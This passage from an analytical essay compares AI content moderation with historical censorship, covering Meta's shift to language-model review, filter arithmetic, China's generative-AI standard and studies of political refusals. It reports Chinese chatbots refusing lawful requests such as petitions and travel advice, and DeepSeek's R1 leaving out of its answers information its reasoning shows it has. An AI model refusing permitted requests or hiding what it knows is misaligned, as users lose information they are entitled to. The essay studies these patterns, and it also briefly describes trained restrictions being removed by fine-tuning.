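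Outside China, companies have clearly cut jobs. TikTok dismissed about 500 people, mostly in Malaysia, as it moved to AI moderation, according to Tech.co's *AI Moderation Leads to Layoffs at TikTok*. It was still replacing moderators in November 2026, and dismissed workers were fighting back, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of its suppliers. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that two months later Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including staff who dealt with abuse on its platforms.

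At Meta, language models have taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and the company planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times). The finding that technology did not affect hiring therefore holds for China before 2023 but clearly not for Meta in 2026.

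Better technology probably explains much of the difference, but the consequences of a miss may matter too. In 2016 a letter calling on Xi Jinping to resign appeared on the Chinese news site Watching News. According to the Open Technology Fund, the authorities arrested all the staff and suspended the company. If one miss can shut down a company, it has good reason to keep paying people to check the filter, even if they rarely find anything.

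### Rare harms and a second filter

In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 was harmful, and the classifier caught 95 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of acceptable ones. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, a million outputs contain 100 harmful ones. The same classifier flags 95 of them along with 9,999 acceptable outputs, so the share of flagged outputs that are harmful falls from about 9 percent to 0.9 percent.

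A second filter helps because it starts with a much less lopsided mixture. Each stage changes the odds that a flagged output is harmful by the same rule:

odds after the stage = odds before the stage × (share of harmful outputs caught ÷ share of acceptable outputs flagged).

For this filter the multiplier is 95 ÷ 1, or 95. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 105 after the first filter. If a second filter is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1. A third such filter raises them to about 86 to 1.

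| Stages passed | Harmful outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

At a minute per flag, people would need 168 hours to check what the first filter flagged, and just over three hours to check what is still flagged after the second. But each stage wrongly clears some harmful outputs, so the total missed rises from five to ten and then to 14.

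A developer can limit these misses by making the first filter oversensitive. If it catches 99.9 percent of harmful outputs and flags 10 percent of acceptable ones, it sends about 100,000 outputs, a tenth of the total, to a more expensive model for review.

All of this depends on the stages making different mistakes. Suppose that half of the first filter's false alarms come from something that also triggers false alarms in the second, such as violent words in a recipe or a computer manual. The second filter will then flag about 5,000 of them again, along with about 50 of the rest. Since it also flags 90 true cases, fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct. It cuts the workload by about half, compared with 98 percent if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated.

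Violations and mistakes can both be rare in practice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent in late 2025, or about one item in 650. That figure covers only what remained after the company had removed what it found. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion items, that could still mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. In the example above, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent would still leave about 1,000 false flags for every 95 true ones.

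### The promise of 2023 and the doubts

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, an argument circulated among AI safety researchers that language models would let authoritarian states censor thoroughly, which they had never had enough staff to do. Tsarist censors let Marx's *Capital* into Russia because they thought it was uninteresting economics. Two of them also passed Nikolai Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?*, which he wrote in prison and which later inspired Lenin. Asked to act as a tsarist censor, GPT-4 raised no objection to a passage about the hero's struggle but flagged one about a commune of seamstresses as dangerous. This was a small and rather easy test, since the model's training data probably covered the novel's later reputation, which the censors of 1863 could not have known.

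The argument about cost was stronger. By one estimate at the time, GPT-4 could read 120,000 words, about as much as a large newspaper publishes in a day, for $7.20, and a smaller model could do it for 36 cents. At those prices, reading a billion 300-word outputs a day would have cost $18 million daily with GPT-4 and $900,000 with the smaller model. Human review of as many outputs, at a minute each, would take 2.1 million people and cost about $29 million a day, even at $420 a month per person, the lowest salary in the Chinese advertisements.

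Sceptics reply that automated review can repeat old faults on a larger scale. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that wrongful removals are a predictable result of asking machines to judge language, culture and context. They quote a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on the removal of posts that might have documented serious crimes. Nobody can know how much evidence has been lost, because the posts may disappear before anyone sees them. A French censor who refused a book at least left a report that Cerf could read two centuries later. York and McSherry also acknowledge an important benefit of machines, which can spare moderators from watching horrific material, although the people who label training data still have to see some of it.

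*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, raises a different objection, which it calls the "authoritarian data problem". When people censor themselves or use coded language, they leave fewer examples of open dissent for a classifier to learn from. Importing posts from foreign platforms helps only partly, because people there write about politics differently.

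In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remark spiked on Chinese platforms before they suppressed it. A filter trained on older posts would have had no examples marking that age as sensitive, but the suppression shows that such a gap can be short. Reviewers like Chen supply the missing examples, and a language model may need only a sentence of explanation where an older classifier needed thousands of labelled posts. The shortage of data therefore probably delays censorship of a new topic more than it prevents it.

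### Language models as reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Meta's recent tests support the optimists on average accuracy. Its new systems made 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more actual violations, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). The gains were larger in some areas. Meta (2026) reported that early versions caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

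In one case, the system detected that someone had taken over an account. The signs were a login from a new place, a changed password and some profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a person. Part of the machine's advantage here comes from combining many records quickly, which is a different task from interpreting a difficult sentence.

Meta's employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account. They said the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

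Both accounts can be true. Results can improve on average while getting worse for unusual cases, and a wrongful removal does more harm when nobody is available to reverse it. And if a system makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but takes twice as many decisions, it makes 74 percent more mistakes in total.

Performance also differs between languages. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and the new ones cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but those figures don't show how well the systems judge each language. In China, Ryan and colleagues found that commercial models, including DeepSeek's, performed poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The country has 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little commercial reason to improve their models in these languages. Some companies advertise for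 human reviewers who can read them, and the state is paying for models that can monitor them. A weak model may let more dissent through in Tibetan, but it may also flag more innocent posts.

How consistent models' verdicts are depends on the task. The leading models that Berlin and Swanda tested agreed closely when they applied one detailed definition at a time. Zhang and colleagues' graders agreed much less when rules conflicted, and Liao and colleagues' graders changed their verdicts when they received all the rules at once. A developer who rearranges the instructions can therefore change a model's verdicts without noticing.

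Machine review is now much cheaper than human review. The Financial Times reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says that quality, not cost, is the reason for the change. Developers could spend part of the savings on second readings and appeals. The reports from Meta's staff suggest that the company has not spent enough on these.

### The same mistake in every copy

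The French office had more than 170 censors, who often disagreed. Reviewers at Chen's company differ too. When he joined, he knew the term "Tiananmen bullet holes", which his colleagues and even his bosses did not recognize. Until he told them, a post with that phrase could stay up or be removed depending on who reviewed it. Once a company adds such a term to its filter, every copy of the filter blocks it.

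This uniformity helps against repeated posting of the same text. Suppose each human reviewer has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain text, independently of the others, and someone posts it 50 times. The chance that the reviewers catch every copy is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Now suppose that identical copies of a model review the posts, and that 10 percent of such texts get past the model. The model has a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50 posts and a 10 percent chance of stopping none. Identical reviewers are therefore far better for an authority that wants to keep a weapon recipe from appearing even once.

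Copies of one model are worse than human reviewers against someone who can change the wording and try again. If each new version has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the model, seven attempts give a 52 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A successful version will then work against every copy until the developer notices. The same wording would get past human reviewers only some of the time.

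Appeals to another copy of the same model fail because the copy makes the same mistakes. If two independent censors each wrongly refuse 20 percent of acceptable books, both will refuse only 4 percent of those books. If the second censor is a copy of the first, both will refuse the same 20 percent.

A single fault can now affect an entire platform. At the end of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta. No individual censor could have caused such an increase, though a fault in one central place is also easier to repair than the habits of 170 people. Replacing the model can have an equally wide effect. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. This resembles replacing every censor on the same day. The written rules may stay the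 same, but which posts are acceptable could suddenly change. Before such a switch, a developer should run both models on the same stored cases and have people examine the ones where the verdicts differ.

Using models from several companies makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. The models may have learned from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views separately. Shared errors are most dangerous when a similar model also checks the results. Meta is starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, and 200 of them are of a kind that neither the removal model nor the measurement model can recognize. The first model removes the other 800, the second detects none of the 200 that remain, and the company reports that it removed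 every violating post.

### Agreeing with the machine

Keeping a person in the process is a common remedy for such errors, but people may accept the machine's decision without questioning it. Psychologists call this automation bias. An institution can strengthen it by making it inconvenient to disagree.

Ryan and colleagues describe an AI system that prosecutors in Shanghai use to review evidence and recommend sentences. If a prosecutor does not want to prosecute when the system recommends it, or prefers probation when the system recommends prison, the system requires a written explanation. The prosecutor must also send a completed approval form to a superior. In both cases, the prosecutor is being more lenient than the system.

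Requiring prosecutors to fill in a form when they object to a recommendation could make a careless prosecutor think again, but it also gives an honest one a reason to accept recommendations he doubts. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation would cause him five times as much trouble as the form, and that he faces no blame for a mistaken objection. He will then object only when he thinks the chance of an error is above 20 percent. If he reviews a hundred recommendations that each have a 15 percent chance of being wrong, he will accept them all, including about 15 that are wrong. The defence can do little to catch these errors, because prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation without disclosing its data, methods or accuracy, according to academics with access to the Shanghai system.

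These rules are evidence about incentives, but a count of how often prosecutors overrule the system would be better evidence of what they do. A similar system in Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing cases by 50 to 70 percent, but they may have saved that time on paperwork or by no longer reading much of the file.

After one filter, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99 percent of the time, while after three filters, a reviewer who approved every flag unread would be right about 99 percent of the time. Careful reading seems like wasted effort in both cases, although the developer pays reviewers to find the exceptions. If reviewers approve 80 percent of flags unread, at least 80 percent of false alarms will get past them, however well they judge the rest.

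Chen could not correct the keyword filter's false alarms because he never saw the posts it blocked. A human reviewer therefore needs a random sample of what the machine blocked and what it passed, as well as the cases it flagged as doubtful.

A developer can use outputs with known correct verdicts to measure how much reviewers defer to the machine, as well as the effect of haste. The developer includes some outputs that the machine has judged wrongly and shows the machine's verdicts to only half of the reviewers. If that half makes more mistakes on those outputs, the machine's verdicts are misleading them.

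Reviewers who defer to a model can also spoil the data that later models learn from. According to heise, Meta's moderation models learned partly from human decisions on appeals. If the people who decide appeals defer to the model, the next version will learn the old model's mistakes as though people had independently confirmed them. Reviewers could prevent much of this by recording their own verdict before they see the machine's.

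## China's content rules for chatbots

In China, a state content-review system now covers AI outputs, which makes it possible to check directly whether the faults of the old censorship offices recur. The government issued interim measures on generative AI in the summer of 2023. According to the summary in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

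### Permission to launch

A company whose chatbot could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. A business building an application on somebody else's filed model only has to register with a local office. According to Digital Policy Alert, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 applications had registered by 28 February 2026. A live product must prominently display its model's name and number, much as an English printer had to put the licence at the front of a book.

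GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing, which leads the country with 216 filed models, cut its average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance.

The CAC approves the producer rather than each text, so the company has to review the chatbot's answers itself, and the state punishes failures. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down services that have not filed. It also says that prosecutors have charged the founder of a service called Alien Chat over pornographic content that the AI generated. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million items, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The number of offending products is about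 eleven times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by February. Many companies may have skipped the procedure, though the regulator may also have counted minor features as products.

### The national standard

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard alongside state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

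The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Many of these would appear in any developer's rules.

A provider must first control its training data. It must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and it can't use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the data it keeps. Assessors check the result by reviewing at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean.

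A companion standard sets further rules for this data. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* finds that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering views of China. The government issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET could not find a public copy of the full text. Outsiders who want to know the current data rules are therefore in a similar position to Soviet authors who had never seen Glavlit's list.

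During training, the provider must treat safety as one of the main measures of an answer's quality. People label examples according to the listed risks, a second person approves each label, and the provider can use the results to adjust the model. Batke and Edelson describe a related practice called "value alignment training", in which developers try to make a chatbot's answers reflect the official values.

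Once the service is running, the provider has to screen users' questions with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It also needs monitoring staff in proportion to its size. Even a model that runs entirely on a phone must have a module that checks its answers against a keyword list and keeps logs.

Before launch, the provider builds a keyword list and three banks of test questions.

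| Material | Minimum size | Minimum updates | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
| General questions | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 questions show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | Monthly | The model refuses at least 95% of 300 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | Monthly | The model refuses at most 5% of 300 |

The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to official values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, so the provider decides what most of the list covers.

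The limit on wrong refusals departs from most earlier censorship. The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, image, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

### How a provider passes or fails

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tests a new chatbot on 1,000 general questions. Human assessors accept 940 of the answers and the checking software accepts 925, which are both passing scores. The chatbot also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, above the maximum of 15. The chatbot fails because it has to meet every requirement.

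The company retrains the model on more harmless questions about Chinese history and tests it again. The model now refuses 286 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of those it should answer, passing each part of the test with one question to spare.

A company could also pass by luck. If the chatbot's true rate of wrong refusals stayed at 7 percent, a new random sample of 300 would contain 15 or fewer wrong refusals about one time in ten. Over five attempts, the company would have roughly a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

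A more serious weakness is that the provider writes the questions. The standard only sets a minimum number for each subject, so a company could fill its bank of questions the model should answer with easy ones about festivals and rivers. Regulators partly remedy this by also conducting their own audits. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, specialized CAC teams focused on whether models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

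The tests also give providers an incentive to have their chatbots repeat the official line. That is the safest response when a chatbot must answer a question about the political system without harming the national image. A provider can therefore meet the limit on refusals without telling users any more than a refusal would.

### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The other five models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. English questions produced fewer refusals, but language mattered much less than where the model came from.

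The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, between 8 and 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models whose accuracy the study measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model with little information about Liu might have made this error without any instruction to hide who he was.

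Most of these models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study's better evidence is that the Chinese and foreign models differed far less on 30 less sensitive questions, since poor technology would have affected those answers too. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least among the Chinese models. That is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model and has academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown causation.

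Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise method on ten newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the cities and the name of the government. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the request was set in China.

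Four American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, so Chinese regulation can't fully explain the pattern. These models may have learned from their training text that such activity is dangerous in China.

Across all the settings in the experiment, the Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organize people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of organizing requests even when the purpose was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism, and the models seem to have inherited that priority.

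However, the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the same models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled them as not mobilizing people 95 percent of the time. The models could draw the distinction but did not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

One of the study's results is a reason for caution about national averages. Among harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra refusals were not significantly more concentrated on politics than on other subjects, and the estimated difference disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

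*InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows how much Chinese companies differ from one another. It measures whether models will write social media posts that promote a given claim. The table shows how often six of the 19 models wrote a post that kept the claim intact. The first two columns each cover 50 claims in four wordings, all in English. The third uses harmful claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese state campaigns, except any that a fact-check found to be true.

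| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Factual criticism of China | Claims from state campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | 13% |

Although GLM 5.2 is Chinese, criticism of China reduced its compliance by only 7 points, a smaller drop than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both DeepSeek models were more willing to promote claims from state campaigns than to repeat accurate criticism of China. The national standard also lists false and harmful information as a risk, but on this evidence DeepSeek's restrictions serve the state's political priorities much better than they protect the public from such information. The test accessed the models through an international service, and the versions people use inside China may behave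 differently.

### The model and the live filter

A downloaded model runs without the company's live filter, so any restrictions that remain must be in the model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still censored its answers when it ran locally. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that none of three other models had flagged as unsafe.

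About 97 percent of R1's censored responses were standard official statements, and fewer than 3 percent were refusals. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it produced a statement that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step in these cases. The national standard rewards official statements like these. R1 came out before the standard took effect, but the standard's drafters had built on technical guidance that the standards committee published in February 2024.

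Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. They also found that OpenAI's o3-mini declined about 83 percent of an older set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects, because many were requests for something harmful. Researchers who used those prompts could mistake refusals caused by ordinary safety training for political censorship.

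*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes less visible omissions. On nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, R1's written reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than its final answer. This suggests that the model left out information it had, though reasoning often repeats the question and can be longer than the answer, which would also raise its keyword count.

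The results for Kimi K3 give a rough estimate of how much the filter and the model each contribute. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. The filter let through the other 145, and K3 wrote an intact post for about 48 of them, or 24 percent of the 200. That is about a third of the prompts that passed the filter, compared with 88 percent for uncontroversial facts. In this test, the model's own behaviour therefore accounted for about 97 of the missing posts and the filter for 55. K3 might also have declined many of the 55 blocked prompts, so removing the filter might not have changed much.

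On the companies' own services, the live filter can end a whole conversation as well as stop a single answer. Ernie Bot showed Pan and Xu's testers a message telling them to change the subject, then erased the conversation. Pan and Xu made their main measurements through direct access to the models, so their results exclude such interruptions and account suspensions, and may understate the censorship an ordinary user in China encounters.

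Developers lose control over the restrictions they trained into a model once they publish it for download. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have altered R1 to answer political questions. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, answered that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

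Training text can also carry an official viewpoint into models that Chinese rules do not cover. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. CAISI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between languages, although it belongs to a government that competes with China.

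*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic. Some of those refusals happened only because the model did not recognize the person.

### Which old faults recur

The standard gives exact numbers for its tests, but several of its categories are as vague as the French censors' "good morals". One covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Each provider has to turn these phrases into keywords, labels and test questions, so we expect companies to set different limits. This is consistent with the measurements, which include refusal rates from 10 to 60 percent in Pan and Xu's study and drops of 7 to 78 points in *InfoOps Bench*. Vague rules are probably only part of the reason, because DeepSeek's two V4 models come from the same company and are subject to the same law, yet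 one was more than twice as likely as the other to repeat criticism of China.

There is also clear evidence of excessive caution. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. More importantly, under the standard, providers should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and answer all others. A lawful petition hardly fits that description, yet ten months after the standard took effect, Liu and colleagues published findings of high refusal rates.

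Incentives like those of the French censors would explain this gap between the rule and the practice. A wrong refusal counts against the provider only if it appears in a test, and the provider chooses most of the test questions. But the provider can lose its service if a forbidden answer spreads online. The 5 percent limit gives it some reason to avoid wrong refusals, but probably much less than it has to avoid forbidden answers. GLM 5.2, a Chinese company's model, nevertheless shows little sign of this caution, at least abroad and in English.

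### The effect on quality

Batke and Edelson write that until recently it was unclear whether building censorship into a model would make it worse in general. Chinese models now perform well enough that the two no longer consider this a concern. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Having less computing power or money could explain a gap of that size even if the content rules had no effect.

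The altered versions of R1 provide a more direct test of whether its political restrictions seriously damaged its general ability. If they had, removing them should have raised its scores. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that these versions refused less while largely preserving R1's benchmark performance. This supports the view that the trained restrictions did little general harm. It doesn't show how much harm filtering the training data does, because editing a model after training doesn't restore the books and articles that were filtered out.

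Training a model to avoid Tiananmen doesn't remove the examples that teach it algebra or programming. The damage appears mainly in answers about politics, history and the law, and benchmarks for mathematics and code would miss most of it. The archives suggested that censoring people could weaken a whole field, because talented Italian scholars moved to safer subjects and Soviet screenwriters found other work, but a model doesn't choose its field.

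## Measuring whether review works

Refusals are the easiest part of review to count. Chatbot testers count them, as do historians who study censors' files. But the number of refusals can fall sharply without readers learning any more than before.

The censorship office in Vitebsk, a regional capital in Soviet Belarus, made 43 deletions in 1953, 49 in 1954, 34 in 1958 and 11 in 1961. *Деятельность Управления по охране военных и государственных тайн в печати* (Yakovleva, 2013) links the fall to a reform of October 1955, which abolished the part-time district censors and made newspaper editors responsible for keeping secrets out of print. Editors now had access to the secret list and made the cuts themselves, and the press stayed as uncritical as before. Other changes may also have lowered the count. By the end of 1957 all but one of the censors had a degree, and their superiors came to treat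 an unjustified deletion as an emergency.

A count of refusals also leaves out books that censors changed heavily and then approved. *Главлитбел*, Guzhalovskii's study of censorship in Soviet Belarus between the wars, describes one such book, a spelling textbook by Yazep Lesik. Censors made more than 60 changes to it in July 1923, and more than 140 to the second edition before they approved it.

Conversely, officials could record a seizure that did little to suppress the book. In Restoration England, agents of Samuel Mearne, a warden of the Stationers' Company, seized 1,500 copies of *A Treatise of Baptism* from the bookseller Francis Smith. Robertson reports that Mearne eventually gave most of them to the bishop of London but apparently kept some. Soon afterwards, two booksellers Mearne favoured had the book reprinted with Smith's name on it, so that the authorities would blame Smith if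 they found it.

### How many English books came under suspicion

McKenzie and Robertson disagree about how much censorship affected English printing between 1641 and 1700. Their figures, 0.4 and 2.75 percent of output respectively, differ mostly because they used different counting methods.

McKenzie started with 75,285 titles and editions from the London trade, excluding periodicals. He assumed that about a quarter of what the trade had printed was lost, which gave a total of about 100,000. He looked for every book mentioned in the journals of both Houses of Parliament, the domestic state papers and the court books of the Stationers' Company. He found about 800, and judged half of them innocent and half suspect to some degree. From this he concluded that the threat of prosecution had hardly affected the trade's business.

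Robertson objects that McKenzie allowed for lost books but not for lost records. Official papers often existed in a single copy, so they were at least as easy to lose as printed books. If the same share of both had disappeared, the losses would cancel out, and McKenzie's figures would give 400 out of 75,285, or 0.53 percent.

McKenzie also counted every edition separately in the total output, but he seems to have counted each suspect book only once. *Eikon Basilike*, published in 1649 under the name of the executed Charles I, appears once in the Commons journals. English printers produced 38 editions of it that year, or about 48 if we include excerpts and adaptations. Counting all of these would raise McKenzie's suspect total by about 12 percent.

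Most of the remaining difference comes from the sources. Robertson added state trials, the proceedings of the Old Bailey, county court records, the Scottish Privy Council's register and the writings of officials such as L'Estrange. At his trial for treason in 1649, the radical pamphleteer John Lilburne had to answer for three pamphlets that appear in none of the records McKenzie used. McKenzie also began his search with printed indexes, which missed some entries.

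| | McKenzie | Robertson |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving titles and editions | 75,285 (London trade) | 90,607 (Britain and its North American colonies) |
| Books assumed lost | 25% | 25% |
| Official records assumed lost | None | 25% |
| Suspect items found | About 400 | At least 2,500 |
| Editions of a suspect book | Apparently counted once | Counted separately |
| Reported share | 0.4% | 2.75% |

Robertson's printed calculation contains a slip. He gives his count as at least 2,500, but he scales up 2,300 to 3,067 and divides by 120,809, which gives 2.5 percent. Starting from 2,500 would give almost exactly the 2.75 percent he reports. Either percentage is about six or seven times McKenzie's.

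Robertson's count is the better one, but it measures how often the government objected to a book. It counts a pamphlet that officials noticed after it had sold out the same as one they stopped at the press. It also can't show what share of forbidden books officials found. If printers produced 5,000 seditious titles and editions in those sixty years, officials noticed half of them, and if printers produced 25,000, they noticed a tenth. Nobody knows the true number, and even unlicensed books can't be counted, because the guild's register left out many licensed ones. For 1676 alone, Robertson mentions at least 148 unregistered books that carry genuine licences.

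The officials' own totals are no more reliable. L'Estrange claimed in 1670 that he had suppressed more than 600 kinds of seditious pamphlet since becoming surveyor. Robertson allows that the true number might be half that, because L'Estrange had a post to justify. Even 300 would be three-quarters of the number McKenzie found for the whole sixty years.

### What the files leave out

A search of every surviving file would still miss the works that nobody wrote and the changes that censors and authors agreed in conversation. French authors could freely visit their censor, and we know about one such change only because Cadet de Saineville mentioned it in his report on Petit's essay. He had urged Petit to remove a passage on offices held for life, which might have displeased the Parlement, and Petit did. Cerf worked from 359 reports for 1769 to 1788, about one for every 47 works in the registers.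 We don't know whether clerks kept these reports by chance or because the cases were unusual.

Kings could block a book without any paperwork. Charles I stopped Robert Filmer's *Patriarcha*, and Charles II stopped Thomas Hobbes's *Behemoth*, although both authors had written in support of the monarchy. For decades neither book appeared in the official records.

Other gaps come from deliberate destruction. According to Kamińska-Chełminiak's *System radzieckiej cenzury w latach dwudziestych i trzydziestych XX wieku* (2024), the secret police destroyed the most important part of Glavlit's archive, covering 1922 to 1937, when they purged the agency in 1937. Destruction on a smaller scale had begun earlier. In December 1926 the directors of the Central Archive announced that Glavlit should destroy the manuscripts it held, as secret material of no further importance, instead of sending them to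 the archive. These included texts with the censors' corrections and books they had rejected. A historian can't correct for this by assuming, as Robertson did, that a fixed share of all records is missing, because the evidence of censorship was more likely to disappear than the published books. In Vitebsk, too, the lost papers include summaries of deletions and reports on the censors' work.

Some surviving records cover only approvals or only refusals, so they can't give a refusal rate on their own. For much of the period from 1820 to 1881, French law required official approval for every new print and, later, photograph. McKee's *The Record of Prints and Photographs which were Refused Authorization for Publication* introduces the registers of refusals, which are evidently incomplete. In Belarus, the surviving figures for 1928 cover approvals, and show that the office authorized 60 books,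 180 stage and film productions and 450 newspaper issues in an average month.

The Soviet wartime totals also omit how many items the censors read. Кухорев, citing the historian Kostyrchenko, reports that between 1 July 1941 and 1 November 1944 censors stopped 33,441 items because of military secrets and 10,790 on ideological grounds, or about 36 a day in all. That would be 4.4 percent of a million items but only 0.04 percent of 100 million. The totals suggest that military secrets accounted for about three-quarters of the stoppages, provided the censors recorded both kinds equally carefully.

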